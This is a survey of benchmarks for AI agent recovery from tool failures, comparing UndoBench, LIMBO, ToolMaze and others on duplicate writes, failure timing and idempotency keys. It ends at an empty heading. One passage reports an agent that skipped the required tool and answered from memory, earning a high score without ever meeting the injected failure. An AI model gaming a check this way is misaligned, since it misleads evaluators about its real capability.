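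Defects in the tools that undo actions are a particular problem for a test of recovery. In the airline part of τ²-bench, cancelling a reservation never frees the seats, and the code contains the log message "Seats release not implemented!!!". According to the documentation of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, a cancelled calendar event will no longer appear in the calendar, but the tool only changes the event's status, and both tools for finding events still return it. As with stubs, this can mislead an agent that checks its work. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that at least 5 of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools do not match their documentation.

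### Failures that leave nothing behind

Two benchmarks from 2026 inject failures. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, which has 270 simulated tools. Nearly half of these are meant to act on the world, for example by booking a flight or sending an email. Each of the 400 tasks has one version without failures and four with them, for a total of 2,000 versions.

A failed tool in ToolMaze returns either an error message or a plausible-looking reply that is wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. The failure affects either one call or every later call to that tool. Some tasks have only one route to the goal, so if the failure is permanent, the agent should stop and report it. Others have several routes, so the agent can switch to another.

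Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when there were no failures. Its success rates with failures appear below, next to the average recovery rate of all nine models. A run counts as a recovery if the agent encountered the failure and responded suitably, whether or not it completed the task. The warning is a longer prompt with a notice that tools may fail and instructions for how to respond.

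| Failure | Sonnet 4.6 success, no warning (%) | Sonnet 4.6 success, with warning (%) | Average recovery rate, with warning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error message, one call | 49.0 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 38.1 |
| Wrong reply, one call | 5.8 | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| Wrong reply, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 17.6 |

On ToolMaze, the agents coped much better with visible errors than with wrong replies. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task success but only about 5 in recovery. Newer models may score higher, but ToolMaze reveals a weakness that ordinary success rates don't show.

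However, it does not detect duplicates. When a call is set to fail, the test software returns a prepared reply without passing the call to the simulated tool. A flight booking that "times out" was therefore never made, so the agent can always retry it safely. Most of the tools keep no state anyway and look up their replies in a fixed table. A few keep some state, such as a calendar that removes a time slot once the agent schedules a meeting in it.

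For writes, the scoring even favours the wrong habit. The one-off errors include timeouts and internal server errors, and Zhu and colleagues treat retrying as the right response to them. They also calculate a recovery cost, which for a successful run is

cost = 1 − c*/c

where c is the number of calls that the agent made from the failure to the end of the task, and c* is the smallest number that would have sufficed. Suppose two calls are enough. An agent that retries blindly and then finishes has a cost of 0, while an agent that first checks whether the booking exists needs three calls and has a cost of 1/3. If the failed call had been a real payment, we would usually prefer the second agent.

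*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) is larger, with 6,800 tasks involving databases, document retrieval, files and scheduling. The failures in these tasks include timeouts, rate limits, authorisation errors, unexpected changes to a tool's input format and misleading error messages. Each agent has a limited number of steps, calls and retries.

The tests used three simple scripted agents and no language models. All three completed 25% of the 1,000 test tasks, and none completed any tasks with rate limits or authorisation errors. On tasks with timeouts, the simplest script had a recovery rate of zero but completed 49.9%, while a script that could repair badly formed calls had a recovery rate of 50.2% and completed 50.2%. Their recovery rates differed widely even though they completed almost the same share of tasks, so I would be wary of using recovery rate alone to compare agents.

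ToolMisuseBench checks the final state of its simulated systems, so it could in principle detect some duplicates. But its software applies each failure before the tool runs, which implies that timed-out writes never take effect. For some tasks, the grader also requires a minimum number of successful calls, which an agent can reach more easily by repeating itself.

Li groups ToolMaze and ToolMisuseBench with several other benchmarks, including ReliabilityBench, that measure whether agents complete tasks despite visible failures. Li says that none of them tracks whether a failed write took effect. The design of ToolMaze confirms this for that benchmark, and the description of ToolMisuseBench suggests the same.

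### Starting from a failed attempt

Recovery-Bench tests how an agent handles another agent's failures rather than its own. As Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) explains, the benchmark builds on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. A weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempts the tasks first. Whenever it fails, another agent starts from its unfinished or broken work.

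In August 2025, the models tested scored 26.3% on average on the original tasks and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench, where they inherited a failed attempt. Some of this drop may be due to harder tasks, because Recovery-Bench keeps only those that GPT-4o mini failed. The changes in ranking are more informative. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best model on the original tasks but came third on Recovery-Bench, while GPT-5 came first on Recovery-Bench after scoring only 20.2% on the original tasks.

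Letta also varied what the second agent received. The agent did best when it got only the altered files and system, worse when it also got a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when it got the full list of those actions. Seeing a record of another agent's mistakes seems to mislead agents more than it helps them.

Recovery-Bench measures whether an agent can repair a bad state that it has inherited. This matters because agents often take over work from people or other agents. But the damage is already there when the run begins, and the agent can usually inspect it. An agent whose payment has just timed out, by contrast, does not know whether there is anything to repair.

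### The benchmarks compared

UndoBench (Sah and colleagues) and LIMBO (Li) are included for contrast because both let a write take effect and then hide this from the agent. The AppWorld entries come from Abrich's audit, and the others come from each benchmark's own description. "Not described" means the source does not settle the point.

| Benchmark | State changes last through the run | Failures are injected | A failed call may have taken effect | The history of effects is graded |
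| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Hell or High Water* | No | Yes | No | No |
| τ-bench | Yes | No | Not described | No, only the final database and the agent's messages |
| τ²-bench | Yes | No | Not described | No, mainly the final state |
| ToolSandbox | Yes | No, but settings such as a disabled network cause errors | Not described | Partly, through milestones and minefields |
| AppWorld | Yes | Not described | Not described | No, only changes in the database |
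| ToolMaze | For some tools | Yes | No | No |
| ToolMisuseBench | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | No, only the final state and the number of calls |
| Recovery-Bench | Yes | No, runs start from a failed attempt | Not described | Not described |
| UndoBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIMBO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers may be able to get a "yes" in the third and fourth columns by adding failures to a benchmark that already keeps state, instead of building a new one. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes such an experiment in AppWorld. The experiment pauses a run at a successful write and restores the database to its state just before or just after that write. The agent is then told that the write succeeded or failed, and it continues. In one of the four combinations, the agent is told that the write failed although the change is in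 the database. This false message is harsher than a timeout, which leaves the outcome unclear, but it creates the same risk of a duplicate. The experiment covers 65 task families and 1,040 continued runs. To grade such runs fairly, AppWorld's tests would also have to count new records wherever a repeated write can create a duplicate.

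## At what moment must a failure strike?

Resending a failed booking call does no harm in ToolMaze but may create a duplicate booking in UndoBench, even if the agent sees the same error. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose when an injected failure strikes, and this choice largely determines what the test can measure.

### The life of a write

When a service handles a write, it accepts the request, starts working on it, commits the effect (makes it permanent) and generates a reply. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes a test framework, AFT-Bench, that logs these stages. In a lost acknowledgement, all of them happen but the reply never arrives.

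More can go wrong on the agent's side. Many harnesses save the agent's progress from time to time so that it can continue after a crash, and a crash can come just before a save. The agent may also have to undo the write later, and the undoing can fail too. Sah and colleagues, who built UndoBench, therefore distinguish five moments of failure. For a flight booking, they might look like this:

| Moment | What happens | What the airline's records contain |
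| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the write | The connection fails before the request arrives | No booking |
| Midway | The airline's system crashes after reserving the seat but before issuing the ticket | Half a booking |
| After the write, before the reply | The airline makes the booking, but its reply gets lost | One booking, unknown to the agent |
| After the reply, before the save | The harness receives the confirmation and then crashes | One booking, which the restarted agent does not remember |
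| During compensation | The agent tries to cancel the booking, but the cancellation fails | Perhaps a booking that should no longer exist |

A failure before the write is the harmless kind described earlier. Li's LIMBO also injects late commits, which are harder to place in the table because the write takes effect only after the agent has seen a timeout.

A request can fail midway because it often sets off several changes. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), agents must record an invoice, which involves updating a row, creating a matching record and setting the record's status. If the service fails partway, the record may exist but lack some of its required fields. An agent that checks only whether the record exists will wrongly conclude that the job is done. The service may also report success after making only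 some of the changes.

### Crashes before a save

An agent that restarts from a save made before it placed a booking has no record of that booking. It has less reason to check whether the booking exists than an agent that has just seen a timeout, because it has no sign that anything went wrong.

This problem seems widespread. *ACRFence* (2026) surveys 12 major agent frameworks and finds that none ensures that a tool call takes effect only once. It also cites analyses in which resuming from a saved state made tools run twice.

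Language models make the problem worse. Conventional software that restarts can often send an identical request, which the service may recognise as a repeat. But a model that runs the same task again may produce different output, as *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out. The paper proposes deriving idempotency keys from a task identifier, so that they stay the same after a restart. It also recommends logging every model output and tool reply so that the harness can replay them instead of calling the model again.

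Xu injected crashes close to this moment, after an action had taken effect but before the runtime had recorded it as complete. Each of the three simpler versions of the runtime ended with an unrecorded effect in all 100 cases, partly because two of them were designed without a lasting log of actions. The full version logged each action before taking it, checked the target system after the crash, and correctly resolved all 100 cases.

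Wang compared two failures that are easy to confuse. In one, the connection breaks but a record of the call survives, so the agent only needs a way to resume it. In the other, the process running the agent loses its records, so the agent needs a copy stored elsewhere. For each failure, Wang ran 72 matched pairs, with one run in each pair including the remedy and the other omitting it. Agents recovered in every run with the remedy and in none without it. The results are so clear-cut because Wang designed each failure to require its remedy, but they show that a test of broken connections reveals little about recovery from lost records.

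### Failures during compensation

Compensation is also a write, so it can fail at any of the earlier moments. For instance, its reply can get lost, and the agent then doesn't know whether the booking still exists. If the compensation was a refund, repeating it may pay the customer twice.

Compensation can also do harm when it succeeds. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice, gets no reply and issues a refund to be safe. If the original payment never went through, the agent has refunded money that nobody paid. The agent should have checked whether the payment went through before issuing the refund, or used a refund tool that does this check itself.

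In another of their examples, an agent has a budget of €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at once. It then notices that it is over budget and cancels both, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller loses €900 even though both booking calls worked correctly.

UndoBench does not test the last two moments. Sah and colleagues could not faithfully reproduce a crash between the reply and the save in their software, and they left failures during compensation for future work.

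### How UndoBench works

UndoBench, published in October 2026, contains 36 workflows from eight areas of business software, including payments, databases, messaging and cloud services. The agent's tasks include renewing a subscription and making an international wire transfer. Sah and colleagues used 24 workflows to develop and validate the benchmark and held back the other 12 for the final test.

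Each test consists of two runs with the same agent, workflow and seed, a number that fixes the random choices in the test environment. Nothing fails in the first run, and the test software injects one failure into the second. The grader checks the final state and a log of every change, so a run that leaves a duplicate does not pass.

The fault-free run shows whether the agent can do the task at all. Sah and colleagues use it to define a conditional recovery rate:

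conditional recovery rate = (pairs in which both runs succeed) / (pairs in which the fault-free run succeeds)

To see why the condition matters, suppose two agents each attempt 100 pairs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the fault-free run succeeds | 90 | 50 |
| Pairs in which the run with a failure succeeds | 45 | 40 |
| Pairs in which both succeed | 45 | 40 |
| Success rate with failures | 45% | 40% |
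| Conditional recovery rate | 50% | 80% |

Agent A is worse than agent B at recovering. A failure stops agent A in half of the tasks it can otherwise do, and agent B in only a fifth. Agent A still scores higher if we measure only success with failures, because it can do more tasks.

The condition may favor agent B, whose 50 tasks may be the easy ones and who might recover less often on the tasks that only agent A can do. Comparing the agents on tasks that both can do is safer, and Sah and colleagues make several such comparisons. The rate is also undefined for a task that no agent completes, as in one file-storage workflow where all 240 fault-free runs in the main study failed.

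### Results for lost acknowledgements

In the main study, every failure struck after the write and before the reply. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, ran the 12 test workflows in two agent frameworks with 20 seeds. The software around the model responded to the failure in one of three ways:

- Naive retry resends the call up to three times, with longer and longer waits.
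- The idempotency method also resends the call, but attaches a key. Only three of the 12 workflows use a service that recognises these keys.
- The journal method keeps its own log of calls. It cannot query the service, so in practice it falls back on a limited number of retries.

This made 2,880 pairs. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the fault-free runs and 39.0% of the runs with a failure. Their conditional recovery rate was 46.7%, so a lost reply stopped them in more than half of the tasks they could otherwise do.

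The idempotency method had a conditional recovery rate of 53.5%, compared with 42.8% for naive retry and 43.9% for the journal. Its lead over naive retry could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 24 percentage points.

Recovery rates varied widely between workflows, which the averages don't show. With naive retry, five workflows had a conditional recovery rate of 0% and three had a rate of 100%. The five at 0% had no protection against repeats, and resending the call caused a duplicate in all 400 runs. One of the three at 100% creates a release tag in Git, a system for managing code. Git rejects a second tag with the same name, so resending the call does no damage. Keys raised the rate where the service recognised them, from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers.

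Sah and colleagues repeated the study with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models succeeded in 79.2% of fault-free runs, but their conditional recovery rate was only 21.5% with naive retry and 33.2% with keys. The surrounding software decided when to retry, so these rates are weak evidence of how the newer models would handle a lost reply on their own.

### The same workflows at three moments

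The most useful comparison for benchmark design covers four workflows that a failure can realistically interrupt midway: changing a database's structure, copying files between storage locations, switching a cloud service to a new version and preparing a software release in Git. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 ran these workflows with failures at three different moments. Sah and colleagues also added a fourth method, check-before-retry, which queries the service and resends the call only if the effect seems to be missing.

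The table gives the conditional recovery rates:

| Method | Before the write (%) | Midway (%) | After the write (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive retry | 77.2 | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| Idempotency keys | 77.4 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Journal | 76.7 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| Check-before-retry | 76.9 | 25.9 | 75.0 |

All four methods are within a percentage point of each other when the failure strikes before the write, but check-before-retry is 29 points ahead of the next best method when the failure strikes after it. The models and workflows are the same in both cases, and only the moment of failure differs.

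This is direct evidence that harmless failures cannot be used to rank recovery methods. A benchmark that injected failures only before the write would put check-before-retry third out of four on these workflows, and last on the full set of 12. Its users might reasonably conclude that checking isn't worth the trouble. The earlier arithmetic about flight searches and bookings predicted such a tie, but it applied to agents that follow a fixed script. Here the methods tied even with language models carrying out the workflows.

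Naive retry shows the same pattern across all 12 workflows. Its conditional recovery rate was 78.4% when the failure came before the write and 21.5% when it came after. The confidence interval for this 57-point gap is wide, from 28 to 85, but even 28 points is a large difference.

About a quarter of the runs with a failure before the write still went wrong, whichever method the agents used. None of these runs produced a duplicate in a task that the agent could otherwise do, so unsafe retries don't seem to be the cause.

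### Why midway failures are so hard

Midway, every method except check-before-retry scored zero. A key does not finish or clean up a request that the service has half completed.

Even check-before-retry succeeded in only one of the four workflows. In the cloud workflow, it found that the new version of the service was already running, skipped the second deployment and went on to redirect the traffic. This worked in all 80 runs. The other three workflows defeated it for different reasons:

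- In the Git workflow, the interrupted operation left behind a lock file, which blocked further commands.
- In the file-copying workflow, a partial upload did not show up in the check, so the method uploaded the file again.
- In the database workflow, the partly created tables did not match the database's catalogue, so the check gave a misleading answer.

An agent might understand that the lock file is blocking its Git commands but be unable to fix the problem without permission to remove the file. None of the methods had repair steps for these cases, so the zeros do not show that a capable agent with suitable tools would fail. A benchmark with midway failures has to either provide a way to repair them or count a clear report of the damage as a good outcome.

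### Why failures should not always come after the write

Failures after the write separate the methods well, but a benchmark that uses only these failures can reward a method for never resending a call. In a separate UndoBench set of 960 pairs with lost acknowledgements, check-before-retry had a conditional recovery rate of 100% on all 11 workflows for which the rate was defined. In seven of these, the method had no way to check whether the write had taken effect. It didn't resend the call, which was right every time because the write had always gone through.

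So an agent that never retries would get a perfect score on these failures. If q is again the share of timeouts that occur after the write, never retrying succeeds in a share q of tasks and blind retry in a share 1 − q. With q = 0.5, each policy succeeds only half the time. A good test therefore mixes failures before and after the write.

The error message must not reveal which kind of failure has occurred. UndoBench's messages may sometimes reveal it. Check-before-retry did as well as the other methods when the failure struck before the write, even though it could not check the state in most workflows. The agents must therefore have sent many of those calls again, perhaps because the error made it clear that the request had never arrived. Li avoids this problem in LIMBO by making the messages identical.

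### Giving every service idempotency keys

The idempotency method did only slightly better than naive retry overall. To find out whether the keys or the services were the cause, Sah and colleagues changed all 12 workflows so that every service recognised keys, then ran another 960 pairs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The conditional recovery rate rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and no run produced a duplicate.

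The agents failed in 21 of the 762 pairs in which the fault-free run had succeeded. In 17 of these, the model's provider returned an error or an invalid response before the agent had called any tool. In the other four, the service blocked a duplicate, but the model later produced an unusable tool call. So the keys worked as intended, and lost replies caused none of the 21 failures.

This experiment covered only failures after the write. Its result does not apply to failures that occur midway, where a service that recognises a repeated request may still have part of the job to finish.

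### How far to trust the UndoBench results

The large number of runs in UndoBench can make its results look more precise than they are. The confidence intervals are wide because the final test has only 12 workflows and the three-moment comparison only four, and repeating a workflow with 20 seeds does not add new tasks. The figures are good evidence that the moment of failure matters, but poor estimates of how often agents recover in general.

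Each run also contains only one failure. In a real outage, both the booking call and the query that checks the booking may fail, which would hurt check-before-retry in particular.

Sah and colleagues added check-before-retry after the main study, so it was not part of their planned comparison. Its lead when the failure comes after the write is large and has an obvious explanation, but it would be good to confirm it on new workflows.

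Finally, the harness controlled the retries. Naive retry always had three further attempts with increasing waits, and Sah and colleagues did not test other schedules. An agent that can decide whether to wait, check or stop might do better or worse.

### Which failures are realistic?

UndoBench's designers chose its failures by hand. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, October 2026) instead bases its mix of failures on problems that developers had reported. The researchers collected discussions from 1,774 public code repositories for tool servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools.

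After filtering, they had 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes. GPT-4o sorted these by the type of failure and by how long it lasted. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 discussions, and their agreement was high. About three-quarters of the discussions did not describe a failure at all. The rest, minus some unclear cases, gave the following mix:

| Type of failure | Share of the mix (%) | How the test software imitates it |
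| --- | --- | --- |
| Error message | 71.2 | Returns an error without running the tool |
| Incorrect reply | 13.7 | Replaces about a third of the words |
| No reply | 8.2 | Hangs without running the tool |
| Badly formed reply | 4.0 | Changes the type of the data |
| Delayed reply | 1.5 | Waits 30 seconds |
| Slightly wrong reply | 1.4 | Changes single characters in a few words |

Permanent failures, which recur on every call until somebody fixes the cause, made up 91.3% of the total. Another 8.0% were intermittent, and only 0.75% affected a single call.

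Iannillo and colleagues tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. The 25 tasks included converting units and finding places on Google Maps. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 10. When the researchers injected failures, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23.

When failures occurred, the larger model kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller one, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. The choice of framework may matter more. LangChain agents lost somewhat less of their score than agents in the other two frameworks, but the evidence for this is weak.

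The scores also included some false successes. One agent did its unit conversions from memory instead of calling the conversion tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Because it never called a tool, it never encountered a failure.

This study shows that common tool failures make an agent's answers much worse, but it cannot show whether the agent leaves duplicates. The judge scored only the answers and did not inspect the resulting state. In 79% of the failure mix, the test software never passes the call to the tool, so the failure comes before any write. When an error is permanent, every retry also fails, so even an agent that retries carelessly cannot book a second flight.

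One-off failures may be more common than their low share suggests. Iannillo and colleagues warn that public bug reports over-represent failures that last and that developers can reproduce. A server with a broken setting fails every time, so somebody will report it. If a reply gets lost once in several thousand calls and the call is repeated, perhaps nobody notices the duplicate, and there may be nothing left to investigate. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), which classifies 407 bug reports from 279 repositories, has the same bias. It finds that faults in settings and configuration are the most common.

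*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 55 people who build these servers. Of these, 67% had seen faults that arise after a tool has run but before its result correctly reaches the agent, and 44% had seen operations time out. The 67% figure doesn't measure lost acknowledgements alone, because it includes garbled results and false success messages as well as missing replies. Only about 5% of the developers invited to the survey responded, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to do so, but the responses still show that failures after a tool has run happen in practice.

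None of these studies measures how often each kind of failure occurs in everyday use. Even if we knew, a realistic mix would be a poor way to compare recovery methods. Suppose 95% of failures strike before the write and 5% after it. With the rates from UndoBench's four workflows, naive retry would recover in 75.5% of cases and check-before-retry in 76.8%. The two methods differ by 32 points on failures after the write, but they would differ by little more than one point overall, and most benchmarks would be too small to detect that. A benchmark can still use realistic shares to estimate overall reliability, as long as it includes enough failures after the write and reports results for each moment separately.

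## How much of recovery depends on the agent, and how much on its tools?

In UndoBench, the harness chose when to resend a failed call, and the service's design determined whether the repeat did damage. The benchmark therefore doesn't show what a capable model would do if it made that choice, or how much the choice would matter, since some tools give an agent few ways to recover. A tool contract is what a tool guarantees about repeats, read-backs, delays and reversal. Li built LIMBO, the simulation of online services described earlier, to vary the model, the harness and the contract separately while keeping the task and the failure the same.

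### How LIMBO works

LIMBO has six services, and their contracts differ roughly as those of real services do:

| Service | Does it accept idempotency keys? | When does a read-back show a new write? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social media posts | Only on Mastodon | At once on LinkedIn, after up to 3 minutes on Weibo, never on X |
| Billing | Yes, for charges | At once |
| Support tickets | No | At once in the list, after up to 2 minutes in the search |
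| Email | No | After up to 2 minutes |
| Database | No | At once |
| Software deployment | No | At once |

Of the eleven kinds of write that have a new effect each time, only two accept a key.

The tasks come from twelve templates. In one, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket with links to the posts and emails a summary. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once. The agent can make up to 40 tool calls. It can also wait, which moves a simulated clock forward, or ask a human operator, who looks up what really happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

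Each run contains at most one of twelve faults:

| What the agent sees | What may have happened |
| --- | --- |
| A timeout | The write never ran; it ran and the reply got lost; it runs 90 seconds after the agent sent it; or it runs between 40 seconds and 2 hours later |
| A server error (HTTP 500) | The write never ran, or it ran anyway |
| A timeout on a batch of rows | The first half of the rows went in |
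| A success message | The write ran twice |
| A clear refusal: overload, rate limit, outage or a renamed input field | The write never ran |

Li tested nine models from five providers, mostly in a simple loop that passes tool calls back and forth. Li also tested some of them in three production harnesses. Across all variations, there were 25,930 runs.

### Why failures have to come in look-alike pairs

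LIMBO mixes harmless and harmful failures by building pairs of worlds with the same task, failed call and error message. The two worlds differ only in whether the write took effect. An agent that always resends the call, or never does, fails in one of them. To do well in both, it has to find out whether the write took effect or make resending the call harmless.

The two worlds need identical wording, and the simulated clock has to advance by the same amount in both. If the agent sends a malformed request, which the service would have rejected anyway, Li returns the real error and saves the fault for the next valid call. Otherwise that request could use up the fault in one world but not in the other.

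*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) shows what a benchmark can miss without such pairs. The agent works for an online shop and must decide whether to ship an order while the customer's card payment is still pending. The payment processor, the accounts, the order system and the bank may contradict one another for several minutes. The 321 tasks include 45 pairs in which both tasks look the same in all four systems when the agent decides, but one payment will go through and the other will fail.

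One of Sharma's nine scripted policies ships as soon as the accounts show that the shop has requested the payment. It handled 65.7% of all tasks exactly right, the second-best result among the policies without inside information. On the pairs, it lost an average of $113 per order when the payment went through and $394 when the payment failed. Its overall average loss of about $254 was the worst of all, slightly worse than choosing at random. Because payments usually succeed, the policy scored well on plain accuracy despite its large losses on the pairs.

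Pairs are easy to get wrong. In an early version of FinalityBench, the simulated delays differed between the two members of a pair, so only one of the 45 pairs stayed identical under all five random seeds. Sharma fixed this and rechecked every pair, but compared the members only at the moment of decision. An agent that waits and keeps looking might still notice a difference before the payment is final.

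### A late commit, second by second

After a late commit, even an agent that checks before it resends can cause a duplicate. Suppose the traveller's airline takes 90 seconds to process the first request:

| Time | What the agent does or sees | Bookings at the airline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Sends the booking request | 0 |
| 20 s | Sees a timeout | 0 |
| 30 s | Lists the traveller's bookings and finds none | 0 |
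| 35 s | Sends the request again and gets a confirmation | 1 |
| 40 s | Reports that the flight is booked | 1 |
| 90 s | Has already finished | 2 |

Every answer the agent received was true when it arrived. In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 did much the same with a LinkedIn post. It saw a timeout, listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and published it again, and the original appeared later. GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and fault, asked the operator and ended with a single post.

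Waiting briefly before checking did not prevent duplicates. In 123 of the late-commit runs, the agent waited at least a minute before resending the write, and all of them ended with a duplicate. Nearly all involved services whose read-backs lag. The agents waited for the documented lag, but they counted it from the error message, and the write could commit after that. For example, if the documented lag is two minutes, an email that leaves at 90 seconds may not show up in the Sent folder until 210 seconds. An agent that sees a timeout at 20 seconds and waits two minutes checks at 140 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again.

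### Why checking alone cannot prevent duplicates

Waiting longer would have saved those emails, but no fixed wait is always long enough. Li proves this for writes that are not idempotent and do not accept an idempotency key. The proof compares two possible worlds after a timeout. In the "lost" world, the original request never takes effect. In the "late" world, it takes effect after a delay d. The proof assumes that the agent's policy depends only on what it observes and, in the lost world, always completes the task within some time T.

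1. In the lost world, nothing happens unless the agent sends the request again. The policy must therefore resend it at some moment no later than T.
2. Now take a late world in which d is longer than T. At the moment of resending, the original has not taken effect yet, so every check up to then has given the same answer as in the lost world.
3. Since the agent has seen the same things in both worlds, it also resends the request in the late world.
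4. The second request takes effect, and then the original does too. The agent has caused a duplicate.

A policy that waits longer has a larger T, but a longer delay defeats it in the same way. Li's own version adds some margin for read-back lag. The argument applies to every agent that relies on checking, however intelligent.

It also shows three ways out. The agent can give up the promise to complete the task if the request was lost, for instance by stopping and reporting the uncertainty. It can ask someone with better information, as GPT-6 Astra did. Or the service can guarantee that every request takes effect within a certain time or not at all. The agent can then wait for that time plus the read-back lag and check once to learn whether the request took effect.

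### Why one key can

The remaining option is an idempotency key. Suppose the service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers repeats with the original result. The agent sends its first request with a key and resends it with the same key until the airline confirms the booking. This produces exactly one booking, because the agent doesn't stop before one is confirmed, and any repeats or network copies carry the same key and so can't create a second. For batches, the service must also continue an interrupted batch where it stopped.

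Wang, who created AFT-Bench, argues more generally that if two situations look the same to an agent but have no safe next step in common, no model can guarantee the right choice. The tool can either show the agent which situation it is in, as a reliable read-back does, or make one step safe in both. An idempotency key makes retrying safe in both, so the agent doesn't need to know what happened to its first request.

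The proof assumes that the service stores the key for long enough, and storage times vary widely between real services. Stripe's documentation page *Idempotent requests* says that keys may be deleted once they are at least 24 hours old, and that reusing a deleted key creates a new request. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. In LIMBO, the long delays last up to two hours, and by their formula a little over a quarter exceed 30 minutes. If an original request arrived 40 minutes late at a service with a 30-minute window, it could create a duplicate even though the agent had used its key correctly.

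### What the nine models did

The first column of results covers faults that an immediate read-back can resolve: lost acknowledgements, server errors that hide a successful write, and half-finished batches. Each figure is the percentage of runs with a duplicate.

| Model | A read-back resolves the fault | Late commit | Redelivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
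| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 (incomplete) | 83 | 84 | 85 |

Li treats the first six as frontier models. After a lost acknowledgement alone, they caused duplicates in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before acting. After a late commit, they caused duplicates in 56% of runs. They were not simply reluctant to write, since the nine models completed between 93% and 100% of tasks when a timeout or server error hid the fact that a write had never run.

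The redelivery column is almost constant because agents get no sign of this fault, and only a key on the first request helps. The 74% mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes accept no key. The models still differ in the late-commit column, where GPT-6 Astra did far better than the others but still failed in a quarter of runs.

To compare the influence of models and tools, Li fitted a statistical model that predicts duplicates from the language model, the tool contract and the type of fault. Li then divided its explanatory power among the three, averaging over the different orders in which they can enter the calculation:

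| Share of the explained variance (%) | All faults together | A read-back resolves the fault | A read-back cannot resolve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 9 | 53 | 8 |
| Tool contract | 36 | 30 | 81 |
| Type of fault | 56 | 18 | 10 |

The choice of model is the largest factor for one group of faults and a minor one for the other. The first column doesn't show this difference, so from that column alone the choice of model seems hardly to matter. Li planned the combined analysis in advance but added the split by fault group later, so the split is exploratory.

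The shares also depend on which models are tested. In a second experiment with only frontier models, the model's share on resolvable faults fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%, because the models differed less from one another. The harness accounted for 3% on resolvable faults and nothing on the others. But the contrast between the two groups of faults appeared in both experiments.

In LIMBO, agents duplicated writes more often with a poor read-back than with none. Among runs where a write without a key had taken effect or was going to, agents duplicated it in about 30% when they had a way to check it and 13% when they did not. Agents that could check trusted an out-of-date answer, while those that could not usually asked the operator. LIMBO's operator always knows the truth, so the 13% would probably be higher in a real company.

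### Keys on every write

The variance shares are correlations. Li also changed the contract directly, by letting every write that was not already idempotent accept a key and explaining this in the tool's description. Nobody told the agents to use the keys, but they attached one in 98% of the runs with faults. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%:

| Fault | Original contracts: runs with a duplicate (%) | Keys on every write: runs with a duplicate (%) |
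| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost acknowledgement | 9 | 4 |
| Server error after a successful write | 21 | 6 |
| Late commit | 61 | 9 |
| Half-finished batch | 25 | 0 |
| Redelivery | 74 | 7 |

The lost-acknowledgement figure is higher than 0.5% because the four models include the weaker MAI-Code 1.1 Flash. Li also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the simple loop and all three production harnesses. In each, its duplicate rate was 35% to 37% with the original contracts and 0% with keys.

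The agent still has to use the key properly. After late commits, agents resent a write with its original key 432 times, and none of these caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first request had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate, because a later key cannot protect a request sent without one. Twice, an agent made up a new key for the retry, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates. A harness could prevent this by assigning one key to each intended action and replacing whatever the model supplies.

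Small changes in wording can matter too. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when no other key was shown. When they added an invalid key described as an "Alternative key string", Luna reused the valid one in 39 of 40. When the description was "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", it did so in only 22 and left the rest unresolved. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. A good contract therefore removes most of the difficulty for strong models, but a weaker model can still misuse it.

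### What waiting costs

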